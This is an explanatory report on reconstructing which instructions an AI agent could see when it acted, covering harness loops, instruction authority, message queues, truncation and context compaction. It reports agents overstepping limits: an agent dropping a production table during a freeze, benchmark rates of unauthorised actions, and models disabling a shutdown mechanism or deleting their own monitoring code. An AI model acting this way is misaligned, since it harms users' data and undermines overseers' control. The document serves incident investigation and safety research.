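# Reconstructing what an AI agent knew at each step of a long task

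## What an agent can see when it chooses an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. It chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, and some tasks take hours. When an agent does damage partway through a task, investigators need to know which instructions and facts were in the model's input at that moment. The usual records, the on-screen chat and the saved session log, do not show this directly.

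Take a user who orders a freeze in the morning: no changes until Monday to the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent carries on with other work, and in the afternoon it deletes a table from that database. The user can scroll up and point to the order. But nobody yet knows whether the order was still in the model's input when the agent issued the delete command. It may have dropped out hours earlier, or it may have been there in plain words. (Replit's coding agent deleted a user's database during such a freeze in 2025.)

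### The agent loop

A language model receives and produces text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the model as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is all the text the model receives on one occasion. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software around the model. It runs the tools, manages the history and determines "what information enters the model context, when it enters, and in what form" (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey).

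Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a context from its instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
2. It sends that context to the model. The model replies with a message for the user or with a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder.
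3. If the reply requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends both the request and the result to the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The model requests a test run, and the harness appends the output, which shows three failures. The model then asks to read two files, edits one, runs the tests again and writes a reply saying the bug is fixed. The model could respond to the failures only because the harness had put the test output into its next context.

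A step is one call to the model, including the text it received and the reply it gave. Many logs use the word "turn", which is ambiguous. Anthropic uses it to mean one pass through the cycle, while Bolin uses it to mean everything from a user's message to the final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

As long as the harness only appends, the next context is the current context plus the model's reply and the tool's output. Codex only appends where it can, because the provider can then reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning. Bolin explains that if the user changes the agent's permissions mid-session, Codex adds a new message at the end and leaves the old one where it was. A context can therefore hold two conflicting statements of what the agent may do, and an investigator who finds one should look for the other.

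When the history gets too long, the agent can no longer see all of it in full. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at one step, including its own reply. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the harness checks at the end of each cycle whether the context has passed a threshold. If it has, the harness starts compaction, which replaces earlier history with a shorter version. Larger windows delay compaction. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 200,000 (about 500 pages) for models it doesn't list. An agent that reads large files all day can still fill a million-token window.

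### Why the context is the only place to look

The model keeps only its weights, the numbers fixed by training, between one step and the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bare model as a "stateless text-completion engine". Programmers who call Claude directly therefore normally have to send the entire conversation again with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*.

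Caching and server-side storage do not give the model information from outside its context. Providers cache the computation for text they have already processed, but they can reuse it only if that text exactly matches the start of the new context. Anthropic also has a beta feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, so the developer sends only the new messages. This feature affects what evidence is available later, because the developer's log of each request no longer contains the whole conversation, and Anthropic deletes its copy within an hour of last use.

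Anthropic lets developers include earlier replies under the model's name that the model never wrote. A promise to respect the freeze could therefore appear in the context even though the model didn't write it, and because the model is stateless, it would have no memory to check the promise against.

Everything the agent knows about its particular task comes from the context, which the harness builds. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) makes the related point that an update to the harness can change how an agent behaves even when the model stays the same. An investigator who records the model's name but not the harness's version therefore leaves out part of what produced the action.

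### What a context contains

Much of a context comes from neither the user nor the model. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with representative token counts and a note of what the user's terminal displays. A selection:

| Item in the context | Tokens | What the user's terminal shows |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the harness's core instructions) | 4,200 | Nothing |
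| Memory files: the user's and project's instructions, and the agent's saved notes | 2,800 | Nothing |
| Names of optional external tools | 120 | Nothing |
| The user's request | 45 | Full text |
| A source file the agent read | 2,400 | One line naming the file |
| Output of a test run | 1,200 | A short notice and the pass count |
| Report from an automatic code formatter | 120 | Nothing |
| The model's explanation of the bug | 800 | Full text |

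Details of the computer and a list of optional skills bring the context to about 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. The user's 45-token request is well under one per cent of the first context. Anthropic says the context window holds "everything Claude knows about your session", including content that never appears in the terminal.

Harnesses also insert reminders during the task. Claude Code adds a note when a file that the agent read earlier has changed on disk, and it supplies instructions for crediting the agent in code changes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that when the agent follows a rule the user never wrote, the rule may have come from one of these reminders. Some Claude models also receive a count of their remaining tokens after each tool call, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. The provider can add text as well. Bolin reports that OpenAI's server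 controls the content of the system message for Codex, so even a perfect copy of what the harness sent would lack some of what the model received.

Text can also be on the screen but not in the context. Suppose the user sees the agent turning to the database and types "stop, that's frozen" while a command is running. Claude Code displays the message at once and marks it as queued, but according to Anthropic, the model reads it only when the running tool calls finish. If the running command is the deletion, the model reads the message after the table is gone. Pressing Escape, by contrast, cancels the running call. A screenshot of the session would make it look as if the model had the message in time to prevent the damage.

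The transcript, the stored record of the session, is better evidence than the screen, but it isn't the same as the context. Claude Code adds each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's computer throughout the session, whereas a context belongs to one step. For example, Anthropic says its API strips the model's reasoning from earlier exchanges before the model processes a new user message, even when the harness sends that reasoning back. A transcript could therefore include the model's careful reasoning about the freeze from ten o'clock, even though that reasoning was no longer in its context at three.

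### Four questions inside "did it know?"

People who ask whether the agent knew about the freeze are usually asking several things at once. It helps to take them separately:

- Did anyone give the agent the instruction?
- Was the instruction in force, meaning that nobody had withdrawn it, it had not expired, and it covered this action?
- Was it visible, meaning that its content was in the context at that step, word for word or in paraphrase?
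- Did it affect what the agent did?

Whether an instruction was sent, still applied, was visible to the model, and influenced its action are separate questions that need different evidence. Message logs show what people sent. Deciding whether an instruction still applied means interpreting what they meant by it, as one would with an instruction to a human employee. Whether the model could see it at a given step is a factual question about the context at that step. Influence is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the model would have done without the instruction. The most direct way to find out is to run the model again with the instruction removed.

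Whether an agent received an instruction, whether the instruction is still in force, and whether the agent can see it are separate questions. Suppose the user announced a freeze at nine and the agent deleted a table at three. If the user announced it only in the team's chat channel, everyone involved knew about the freeze but the agent never received the instruction. If the user typed it into the session, but the harness summarised the history at one o'clock and left it out, the agent had received the instruction and it was still in force, but it was not visible at three. If there was no summary, and the user wrote "go ahead and clear out the old tables" at noon, the freeze was still in the context word for word, but it is unclear whether the noon message lifted it. A memory file might also still contain last month's expired freeze, so that the agent sees an instruction nobody means to enforce.

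An order's presence in the context also doesn't determine whether it influences the agent's action. A visible order has no influence if the model would have deleted the table just as often without it. An order can also change the action without preventing it, as when an agent takes a backup and then deletes the table anyway. It can even influence the agent after it has left the context. Suppose that at half past nine the model responded to the freeze by writing a plan to run everything on a test copy of the database. If the one o'clock summary keeps the plan but omits the freeze, the order still affects the agent's actions through the plan, although none of the order's content remains in the context.

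### What training supplies and what it cannot

An agent's knowledge of its task comes only from its context, but its knowledge of the world also comes from its weights. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls what is in the weights parametric memory, and attributes everything Claude knows to either that or the current context.

Any capable model has knowledge of the first sort, such as that deleting production data is dangerous, that backups matter, and that one should ask before doing something irreversible. But the agent can learn only from the context that this database is frozen until Monday, because that is a fact about one company in one week. Showing that the freeze was missing from the context therefore clears the agent of defying it. The deletion was still reckless if it would have been a bad idea without the freeze.

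However, a model can only apply its general knowledge if the context contains the relevant facts. It may know that production databases need care but be unable to tell that the one called "main-2" is production. An investigator should look for missing facts as well as missing rules, by checking what the tool results revealed about the target, whether a backup existed, and which environment the agent was connected to.

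If a freeze notice is in a project file that the agent could have opened but didn't, the notice is not visible in the sense used here, and the agent can be faulted for not checking. Anthropic notes that Claude is more likely to search and read before answering at higher effort levels, so the incident record should also include the effort setting.

### Mistake or misalignment

The right response to an incident depends heavily on what the agent knew when it acted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes two ways an AI system can cause harm its developer did not intend. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, it does not know that its outputs will lead to the harm. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that is unaware that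 a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. The outage results from missing information rather than from a fault in the agent's aims.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies the distinction to single actions. An action is misaligned if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising. The post's example is a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive defences.

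In the freeze case, an agent whose context contained no trace of the freeze cannot have knowingly broken it. If the freeze was in its context, the agent may have broken it knowingly, but that still needs proof. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on this problem, starts from the observation that confusion can produce the same action as bad intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction in their context to allow shutdown. They were unsure whether the instruction or the maths took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the researchers made the priority clear.

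Shah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition relies on "a very expansive notion" of "knowing". It includes cases where training has given the model an "instinctive" bias or taught it to believe honestly that some harmful action is good. If the freeze order was missing from the agent's context, the agent did not defy that order, but training may still have made it careless with other people's data.

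A company that mistakes a lost instruction for defiance may retrain the model, but the harness will still drop the next freeze just as it dropped this one. If the model defied the instruction and the company thinks it was lost, the company will copy the rule into a memory file, where the model will have it at every step and may break it again.

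## Which instructions applied when the agent acted

An investigator has to establish that the freeze was still in effect before asking whether the agent could see it. A long session can contain dozens of instructions, including the user's messages, the harness's standard text, a project file, and a setting someone changed partway through. Some will have expired by the time the agent acts, and some never covered databases. To sort them out, the investigator can list every instruction with its dates and apply the same test to each.

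### The list and the test

Each entry in the list records:

- the exact wording
- who issued the instruction, and with what authority
- when they sent it
- the first step whose context contained it
- which actions it covers
- when it ended, and whether someone withdrew it, someone replaced it or it expired

The list has to quote each instruction exactly, because "no code changes" and "no changes to production" forbid different things, and a careless paraphrase in an incident report can turn one into the other. A message that withdraws or narrows an earlier instruction gets its own entry, since it has its own author and delivery time. The list also includes instructions that never reached the agent, with the "first step" field left blank.

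Now suppose somebody issued an instruction at time *s*, it ended at time *e* (infinity if nothing has ended it), and it covers a set of actions *C*. The instruction is in force at step *t* for action *a* if

*s* < *t* < *e*, and *a* is in *C*.

The best value for *t* is the moment the harness sent the context to the model, because nothing sent later could have affected the model's choice.

The "first step" field gives only the earliest step at which the agent could have known about the instruction, and the test does not use it.

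### When an instruction ends and what it covers

The date of issue is usually easy to look up. Most disputes are about the other two conditions.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of standing rules, called side constraints in the paper. These are instructions that limit how the agent works and keep applying after the turn in which the user gave them. By the paper's definition, a standing rule holds until someone revises or revokes it or its scope ends. A freeze with no end date therefore still applies after six quiet hours and forty unrelated tasks. It can still end without an announcement if its scope runs out. "We're frozen for the release" stops applying once the release has shipped, so the investigator needs the date of the release.

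OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires every grant of autonomy to include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. The document also recommends recording each grant in a structured form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. If a harness did this, investigators would already have part of their list of the instructions that applied.

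A later "go ahead" is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment modelled on the inbox deletion of February 2026. The user says "don't act until I tell you to" and later types something like "continue", which the researchers count as a prompt to resume work, not as permission to delete. That seems right, because the work was to suggest deletions.

"Go ahead and clear out the old tables" is more specific, and its meaning depends on the message it answered. If the agent had just proposed dropping twelve named tables from production and had mentioned the freeze, the reply lifts the freeze for those twelve tables. If the agent had proposed tidying up without saying where, the user couldn't have recognised that they were approving an exception to the freeze. Many real exchanges fall between these two cases, and the list should then include both readings. OpenAI wants its models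 to lean towards asking before a potentially harmful action when an instruction seems out of line with what the user otherwise wants. An investigator who can't decide whether the message lifted the freeze can therefore still fault the agent for deleting without asking.

It can be unclear whether a ban on "code changes" covers a database command, a question that also arises in the Replit freeze. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover the command, which alters data but no code. But people freeze code to keep a working system working, and deleting its data will break it more thoroughly than most edits would. OpenAI tells its models to respect both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, which favours the broader reading. Evidence about the particular team is better than either general argument, such as whether anyone changed the database during earlier freezes and how the agent replied when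 it first received the order. If the agent wrote "I won't touch production until Monday", it understood the ban broadly at that step, and a narrow reading offered after the damage is much less convincing.

### Whose instruction prevails

Two instructions can both pass the test and still pull in opposite directions. For these cases OpenAI publishes an order of authority, from highest to lowest:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Model Spec itself.
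2. System: further rules from OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever built the application on OpenAI's models.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that give way even to hints in the context.
6. No authority: the model's own messages, tool results, quoted text and attachments.

An instruction from a higher level overrides one from a lower level, and within the same level a later message overrides an earlier one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls root and system rules hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. OpenAI adopted this order in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to it up to and including the August 2026 revision.

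In this scheme, only OpenAI can issue system-level instructions, so the text that other companies' harnesses send as a "system prompt" would rank as developer text.

The bottom level, the agent's own messages, matters most for incidents. These messages have no authority, so if the agent writes at one o'clock that "the freeze appears to be over", the freeze is still in force. Likewise, a plan it wrote that includes dropping tables does not authorize it to drop them.

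A rule in a code comment also starts at the bottom level, because the agent reads it as a tool result. But OpenAI makes an exception. A user who asks for a new feature implicitly gives authority to relevant code comments and to the project's README and AGENTS files (the latter hold instructions for coding agents). So a comment saying "do not drop this table, billing reads it" counts as an instruction if the agent comes across it while doing the work. But it would be strange to read a feature request as letting an unknown programmer cancel the user's own freeze with a comment saying "old tables, safe to drop". Even a comment without authority is information, and an agent that has read the first one knows that billing depends on the table.

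When a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, the list should give the earlier one an end time. It shouldn't do so when a higher-level instruction overrides a lower one, because the lower one applies again if someone withdraws the higher one. In many apparent conflicts, the agent can follow both instructions. For example, if the developer writes "don't ask for confirmation" and the user writes "no production changes without my approval", the agent can leave production alone and report what it left undone. Other conflicts are real, as in the shutdown tests, where the models had one instruction to solve the problems and another to allow shutdown.

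The published order ranks kinds of message but does not rank the people who send them. This matters in OpenClaw, an agent harness that takes messages from chat services such as Telegram and Discord. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* documents that, by default, one user's message can join work that another user started, with the permissions of the user who started it. Suppose Alice starts the work and orders a freeze, and Bob later says "go ahead". Because both are users, Bob's message supersedes Alice's under OpenAI's rule, even if Alice owns the database and Bob joined the company last week. Only the company's own rules can determine who may lift a freeze, so the investigator will have to obtain them.

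The harness also determines which level a piece of text gets. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users and other data the model needs, as a catch-all. A harness that pastes a year-old project file into a user message may give it the same rank as something the user typed a minute ago. The order also doesn't settle whether a later message contradicts an earlier one. OpenAI acknowledges that it can be hard to tell a follow-up from a change of subject, and tells the model to assume that the earlier context still matters when that is plausible, which favours the freeze in doubtful cases.

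The order describes OpenAI's goal, and the company acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully meet it. The order helps establish what the agent should have done, but it isn't evidence that the agent did it.

### Sent and delivered

The step in the "first step" field can come hours after the time in the "sent" field, because a message to a busy agent has to wait. How long it waits depends on the harness. Some harnesses hold new messages until the end of the run, which is everything the agent does between a user's message and its final answer. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes this as the default in the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and Replit's *Message Queue* describes the same behavior in Replit's agent. In Augment Code, a coding assistant that runs in the programmer's editor, pressing Enter queues the message until the agent is idle.

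Other harnesses deliver the message between steps. GitHub offers this as an option, in which the harness inserts the message before the next model call, or puts it at the front of the queue if the run ends first. *Steer, Don't Queue* reports that the coding agent Amp changed its default, so messages that used to wait for the agent to finish now go in at the next opportunity. A message sent at the same point in the work would have arrived at a different step after that update than before it, which is another reason to record the harness's version.

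Even a message delivered between steps can arrive too late to stop an action. Suppose the model in OpenClaw has issued three tool calls, and the user's "stop, that's frozen" arrives just before the first one starts. OpenClaw launches the first call without checking for new messages. If it is running the calls one after another, it checks before the second, skips the remaining two and gives the model the placeholder result "Skipped to process an incoming message." for each. If it is running them in parallel, all three go ahead. The model receives the user's message only after that.

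The placeholders help date the delivery, but a skipped call doesn't prove that the user wrote anything. A report from a subagent (a second agent that the main one has given part of the task) can also cause a skip.

Messages in a queue can also change before the agent receives them. Replit lets users edit, delete and reorder queued messages, and it works through the queue automatically only while the user's workspace is connected. A user may honestly remember typing a freeze that they later edited. Reordering is worse for the investigator, because the order of messages determines which instruction takes precedence when both are at the same level. If the user typed the freeze last but dragged it to the top of the queue, the model receives the clear-out order after the freeze.

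According to OpenClaw, neither a visible message nor an acknowledgement shows that the running agent has taken the message in. When OpenClaw works through OpenAI's Codex, a transcript entry confirms only that the harness stored the message, not that a later call to the model included it. Claude Code checks each message that one session sends to another and, according to Anthropic, may hold it undelivered. The safest value for "first step" comes from the context itself. If the context isn't available, the first reply that plainly responds to the message gives the latest step at which the message could have first reached the model.

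Typing "stop" is also different from pressing a stop button. The typed word is queued like any other message, and OpenClaw's documentation states that sending it doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. OpenClaw's stop command, by contrast, aborts the run. Augment Code and Replit have their own ways to interrupt the agent. In Claude Code, pressing Escape interrupts the agent, though Anthropic's *Interactive mode* notes that the agent keeps the work done so far. The list should show which of these the user did.

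### How often agents exceed their authority

Investigators also need some idea of how often agents overstep their authority when their instructions were delivered correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, published one measurement in October 2026 in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They take their idea of authority from the law of agency, in which one person acts on another's behalf and under that person's control. Acting outside the scope of that authority is a breach whether or not harm follows.

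They make this testable with an "authorization contract", which has three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of specific actions the user did not authorise. The agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action on that list. In one example, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but along the way it exceeds its authority by posting a reply containing sensitive code through the user's account.

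The researchers started from 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks, from office work to healthcare. Each task puts pressure on the agent, such as an expired instruction that still looks applicable, two conflicting permissions from the user, or a forged approval. Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, attempted every task in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Nothing technical blocked the forbidden actions, since being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed.

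Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The timing of a question also matters when reading a transcript. Of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent asked the user something, the first question came after the first forbidden action in 214.

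A model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged each run against its contract, and a human checker agreed with 97 of 100 verdicts on authority. One disagreement was about what an instruction covered. The user had asked the agent to send some performance dates, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The checker thought this went beyond the instruction and the model didn't, though both had the contract in front of them. Two judges could just as easily disagree about what "code changes" covers.

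*SNARE* (2026), a test of coding agents on harmless requests, found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of tasks. The runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so most of the agents that overstepped had no long history in which to lose an instruction. The researchers deliberately left out any text that would reveal the forbidden action, so the agents had to infer the limits, and the result does not show how often agents break an explicit freeze. Stating the limits seems to matter a great deal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared pairs of harmless coding tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was authorised to do. In Claude Code, removing that statement raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

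Agents commonly overstep unstated limits, but in short tests they overstep stated ones much less often. So when an agent breaks a written freeze late in a long session, there is some reason to suspect that the instruction was no longer in its context.

### A worked list

In an invented case, an agent drops the table "orders_old" from the production database at step 212, on Thursday at 15:02. The investigator's list has five entries.

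| | Wording | Issuer and authority | Sent | First step | Covers | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Work without asking for routine confirmations." | Harness maker (developer) | Before the session | 1 | Routine confirmations | No |
| 2 | "Code freeze: no changes to production until Monday." | Maya (user) | Thursday 09:00 | 3 | Any change to production, including its data | Monday |
| 3 | "Old tables, safe to drop." | Unknown author of a code comment (none) | Last year | 88 | Tables with "old" in the name | No |
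| 4 | "Go ahead and clear out the old tables." | Maya (user) | Thursday 12:04 | 121 | Old tables on the test copy, which the agent had just offered to clear | Thursday 12:30, when the agent finished |
| 5 | "Leave orders_old alone, finance needs it." | Maya (user) | Thursday 14:58 | 219 | Any change to that table | No |

Entry 2 passes the test. Maya issued it six hours before the deletion, it stays in force until Monday, and dropping a table is a change to production. If she had typed only "code freeze", an investigator would have to infer that she also meant to rule out dropping tables, and the conclusion would be less certain.

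None of the other entries lifts the freeze. Entry 1 lets the agent skip routine questions but doesn't permit it to delete anything. Entry 3 cannot override Maya's order. Entry 4 is Maya's reply to the agent's offer to clear the test copy, and the agent had finished that job by half past twelve. Entry 4 needs the most careful check because if the agent's offer had named the production tables, Maya's reply would have lifted the freeze for them and the verdict on entry 2 would be reversed.

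Entry 5 was also in force, since Maya sent it four minutes before the deletion. But it sat in the queue until step 219, so the agent broke it before receiving it.

The verdict is that the agent broke an active freeze it had received at step 3. The list can't show whether the freeze was still in the agent's context 209 steps later.

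## How earlier text is cut, cleared or summarised

In the worked case, the agent received Maya's freeze at step 3 and dropped the table at step 212. Between those steps, the harness may have shortened the history several times. It can cut the oldest messages, clear old tool results, discard the model's earlier reasoning, or replace the history with a summary. An investigator needs to know which of these happened, because each removes different information.

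### Truncation

The simplest way to make a long history fit is to delete part of it without replacing it. OpenAI offers developers a setting for this, but it is off by default, so a request that exceeds the context window fails with an error. When the setting is "auto", the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation, according to *Module*, a reference page for OpenAI's Ruby library. According to an older version of the documentation, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *Documentation issues*, the service dropped items from the middle. A freeze in the user's first message would be among the first items dropped under the current wording, but would probably have survived a cut from the middle.

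Some harnesses truncate the history themselves. TanStack's *Compaction* documents a library for agents that, by default, drops the oldest messages once the history passes a limit set by the programmer. It leaves the stored transcript unchanged. Atlassian's *Agent Context Pruning* calls this method a poor fit for coding agents, because an early message may contain a constraint or the user's goal, while much of the history's length comes from search results and command output in the middle of the run.

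Truncation can also remove more than the documentation suggests. In the forum thread *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, developers found that "auto" shortened inputs that were well within the model's window. One of them measured a single text at 136,958 tokens with the setting off and 72,002 with it on. The service returned no error, and the token count was the only sign that anything was missing. When the developer split a text of about the same length into two messages of under 70,000 tokens each, all of it went through. The tests don't show which part of the text the service removed, so if a user had pasted in a long operations manual that mentioned the freeze, the model might have received the manual without that passage.

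### Clearing old tool results

File contents and command output fill a context much faster than conversation does, so many harnesses remove old tool results first. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, does this. After each of the model's turns, OpenCode keeps the last exchange between user and agent, and up to 40,000 tokens of the most recent tool outputs. It replaces each older output with the placeholder "Old tool result content cleared" but leaves the tool's name and arguments in place. It clears outputs only if doing so would free at least 20,000 tokens, so clearing starts once roughly 60,000 tokens of tool output have built up.

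Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that runs on the company's servers. By default, it starts when the input passes 100,000 tokens and keeps only the three most recent tool calls with their results. Developers can change both numbers, exempt particular tools, or have the service clear the arguments of old calls as well. With the default settings, an agent that learned four calls ago that "main-2" is the production database can lose that fact at the next clearing. The model can see from the placeholder that something was removed, and Anthropic intends clearing for results that the agent can fetch again, but the agent has to think of fetching them.

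Clearing doesn't remove the user's messages, so a freeze notice that the user typed stays in the context. If the agent read about the freeze with a tool, that notice can be cleared like any other tool result.

The record that clearing leaves depends on which system does it. Anthropic's service reports each edit in its reply to the developer, with the number of tool results and tokens it removed, while the developer's own copy of the history stays complete. OpenClaw trims old results in memory for each request and doesn't save the trimmed version, so its transcript still contains results that the model no longer received. Since clearing follows fixed rules, an investigator who has the settings and the token counts can often work out which results were missing at a given step.

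### Removing earlier reasoning

Some Claude models keep all their reasoning from earlier turns by default, while others do not. Developers can also set how many recent turns keep their reasoning. If they switch on the clearing of old reasoning without giving a number, Anthropic keeps the reasoning from one turn only. A turn lasts until the user writes something, and tool results don't end it. An agent can therefore work alone for hours with its reasoning intact, then lose all of it when the user sends a short message.

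Clearing the model's earlier reasoning leaves the instruction about the code freeze and the tool results in place, but it removes any conclusion the model didn't write in a visible reply. Suppose the agent worked out at ten o'clock that the "code freeze" also covers database commands. If it recorded that only in its reasoning, it has to interpret the instruction again at three o'clock, and it may decide differently.

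The effect of losing reasoning varies by model. Salle and colleagues removed reasoning from the history before each summary, then scored the agents on PaperBench, which tests how well agents reproduce machine-learning papers. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not get worse.

### A fault that removed reasoning by mistake

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why, for two weeks in spring 2026, Claude Code removed reasoning it was supposed to keep. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Their cached computation had expired, so resuming them would be slow and expensive. To reduce the cost, the harness was meant to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to normal.

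A bug kept clearing old reasoning at every later turn. Each request set the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind what it was currently doing. Anthropic writes that Claude carried on "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing".

Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Some also noticed they were reaching their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic attributes to cache misses caused by the bug. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the company's own use of the product all missed the bug. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which made it harder to reproduce, and the engineers needed over a week to find the cause.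 They fixed it on 10 April in version 2.1.101. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the models themselves did not cause the problems.

Anyone investigating a Claude Code incident from those two weeks should check whether the session used Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, the two affected models, and whether it had ever been idle for more than an hour.

Anthropic describes another fault from the same spring. From 16 to 20 April, Claude Code's system prompt included an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Once the model's reasoning has been removed, its conclusions survive in the visible text, so such a limit probably leaves fewer of them for later steps.

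### Compaction step by step

Compaction removes the most text at once, and a model decides what to keep. The usual procedure is:

1. After each reply, the harness compares the number of tokens used with a threshold.
2. Once the count passes the threshold, the harness adds a message asking the model to summarise the work so far.
3. The model writes the summary, and the harness removes the history from the context.
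4. The harness starts a new context from the system prompt, the summary and usually an instruction to continue.

In an example from Anthropic, summarising reduces a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000. A rule from the user's first message then remains in the context only if the summary restates it.

Compaction usually starts when the context window is 90 to 95 per cent full, according to Salle and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* lists 90 per cent as the default for Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. Other systems start compaction at a fixed number of tokens. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Compaction* lists a default of 150,000 tokens for compaction on the company's servers, and the company's SDK has a separate default.

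| Where compaction runs | Default trigger | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Near the limit; the exact point depends on the model and settings | A "Conversation compacted" notice, without the summary |
| Anthropic's servers (Anthropic) | 150,000 tokens | A readable summary in the reply to the developer |
| Anthropic's SDK (Anthropic) | 100,000 tokens | A readable summary in place of the history |
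| OpenAI's servers (OpenAI) | Whatever the developer sets; 200,000 tokens in its examples | An encrypted item in the reply |
| OpenClaw (OpenClaw) | Near or over the window's limit | A summary in the transcript and a running count in the status display; no notice by default |

An investigator can't rule out compaction just because the context window still had room. A model with a million-token window may have its history summarised at 150,000 tokens. Claude Code users can also lower the threshold or compact by hand, and the harness compacts some conversations left idle. The token count that triggers compaction can be wrong too. In an example from Anthropic, a web search makes the SDK count 334,400 tokens when the conversation may hold only 63,000, so it compacts far too early.

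A summary's date can also mislead readers about when the summary replaced the full history. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to write the summary in the background while the agent keeps working. The agent has the full history until the harness replaces it with the summary, possibly several steps after requesting the summary.

The summary prompt partly determines what the summary keeps. The default prompt in Anthropic's SDK asks for any "clarifications or constraints" the user specified, and for any promises made to the user. The default on Anthropic's servers is vaguer, asking for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", without mentioning constraints. A custom prompt replaces the default completely. Anthropic's sample custom prompt tells the model to focus on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, none of which covers a freeze.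 The incident record should therefore include the summary prompt.

Compaction can also change who an instruction appears to come from. In the SDK example, the summary goes into the new history as a message from the model. If the summary mentions Maya's freeze, the context now contains the freeze only as something the agent wrote. Maya's order is still in force, but a model trained on a ranking of authority like OpenAI's, where its own messages have no authority, could give it less weight.

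### When summaries replace summaries

After one compaction, the history starts with a summary. The next compaction summarises that summary along with whatever has happened since, so a rule missing from the first summary can't reach the second through it. Rewording also carries over. If the first summary turns "no changes to production until Monday" into "code freeze until Monday", the second is based only on the looser wording.

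Compaction can happen many times in one task. When Salle and colleagues set the compaction threshold at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. With the threshold at 380,000, those models and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 0.7 and 2 compactions per run. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a given rule, independently of the others, the rule would have about a 21% chance of surviving 15 compactions (0.9 to the power of 15). Real summaries probably aren't independent, since a rule that one summary states prominently is easier to copy into the next. Even so, the researchers found that more rules went missing as compactions accumulated.

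When a summary omits a rule, the agent can regain it only if the user repeats it, the agent opens a file that contains it, or the harness reloads such a file. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to disk before each compaction and stating its location in the summary. This makes every lost rule recoverable in principle, but the agent has little reason to look for a rule it no longer knows about.

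### What the harness puts back

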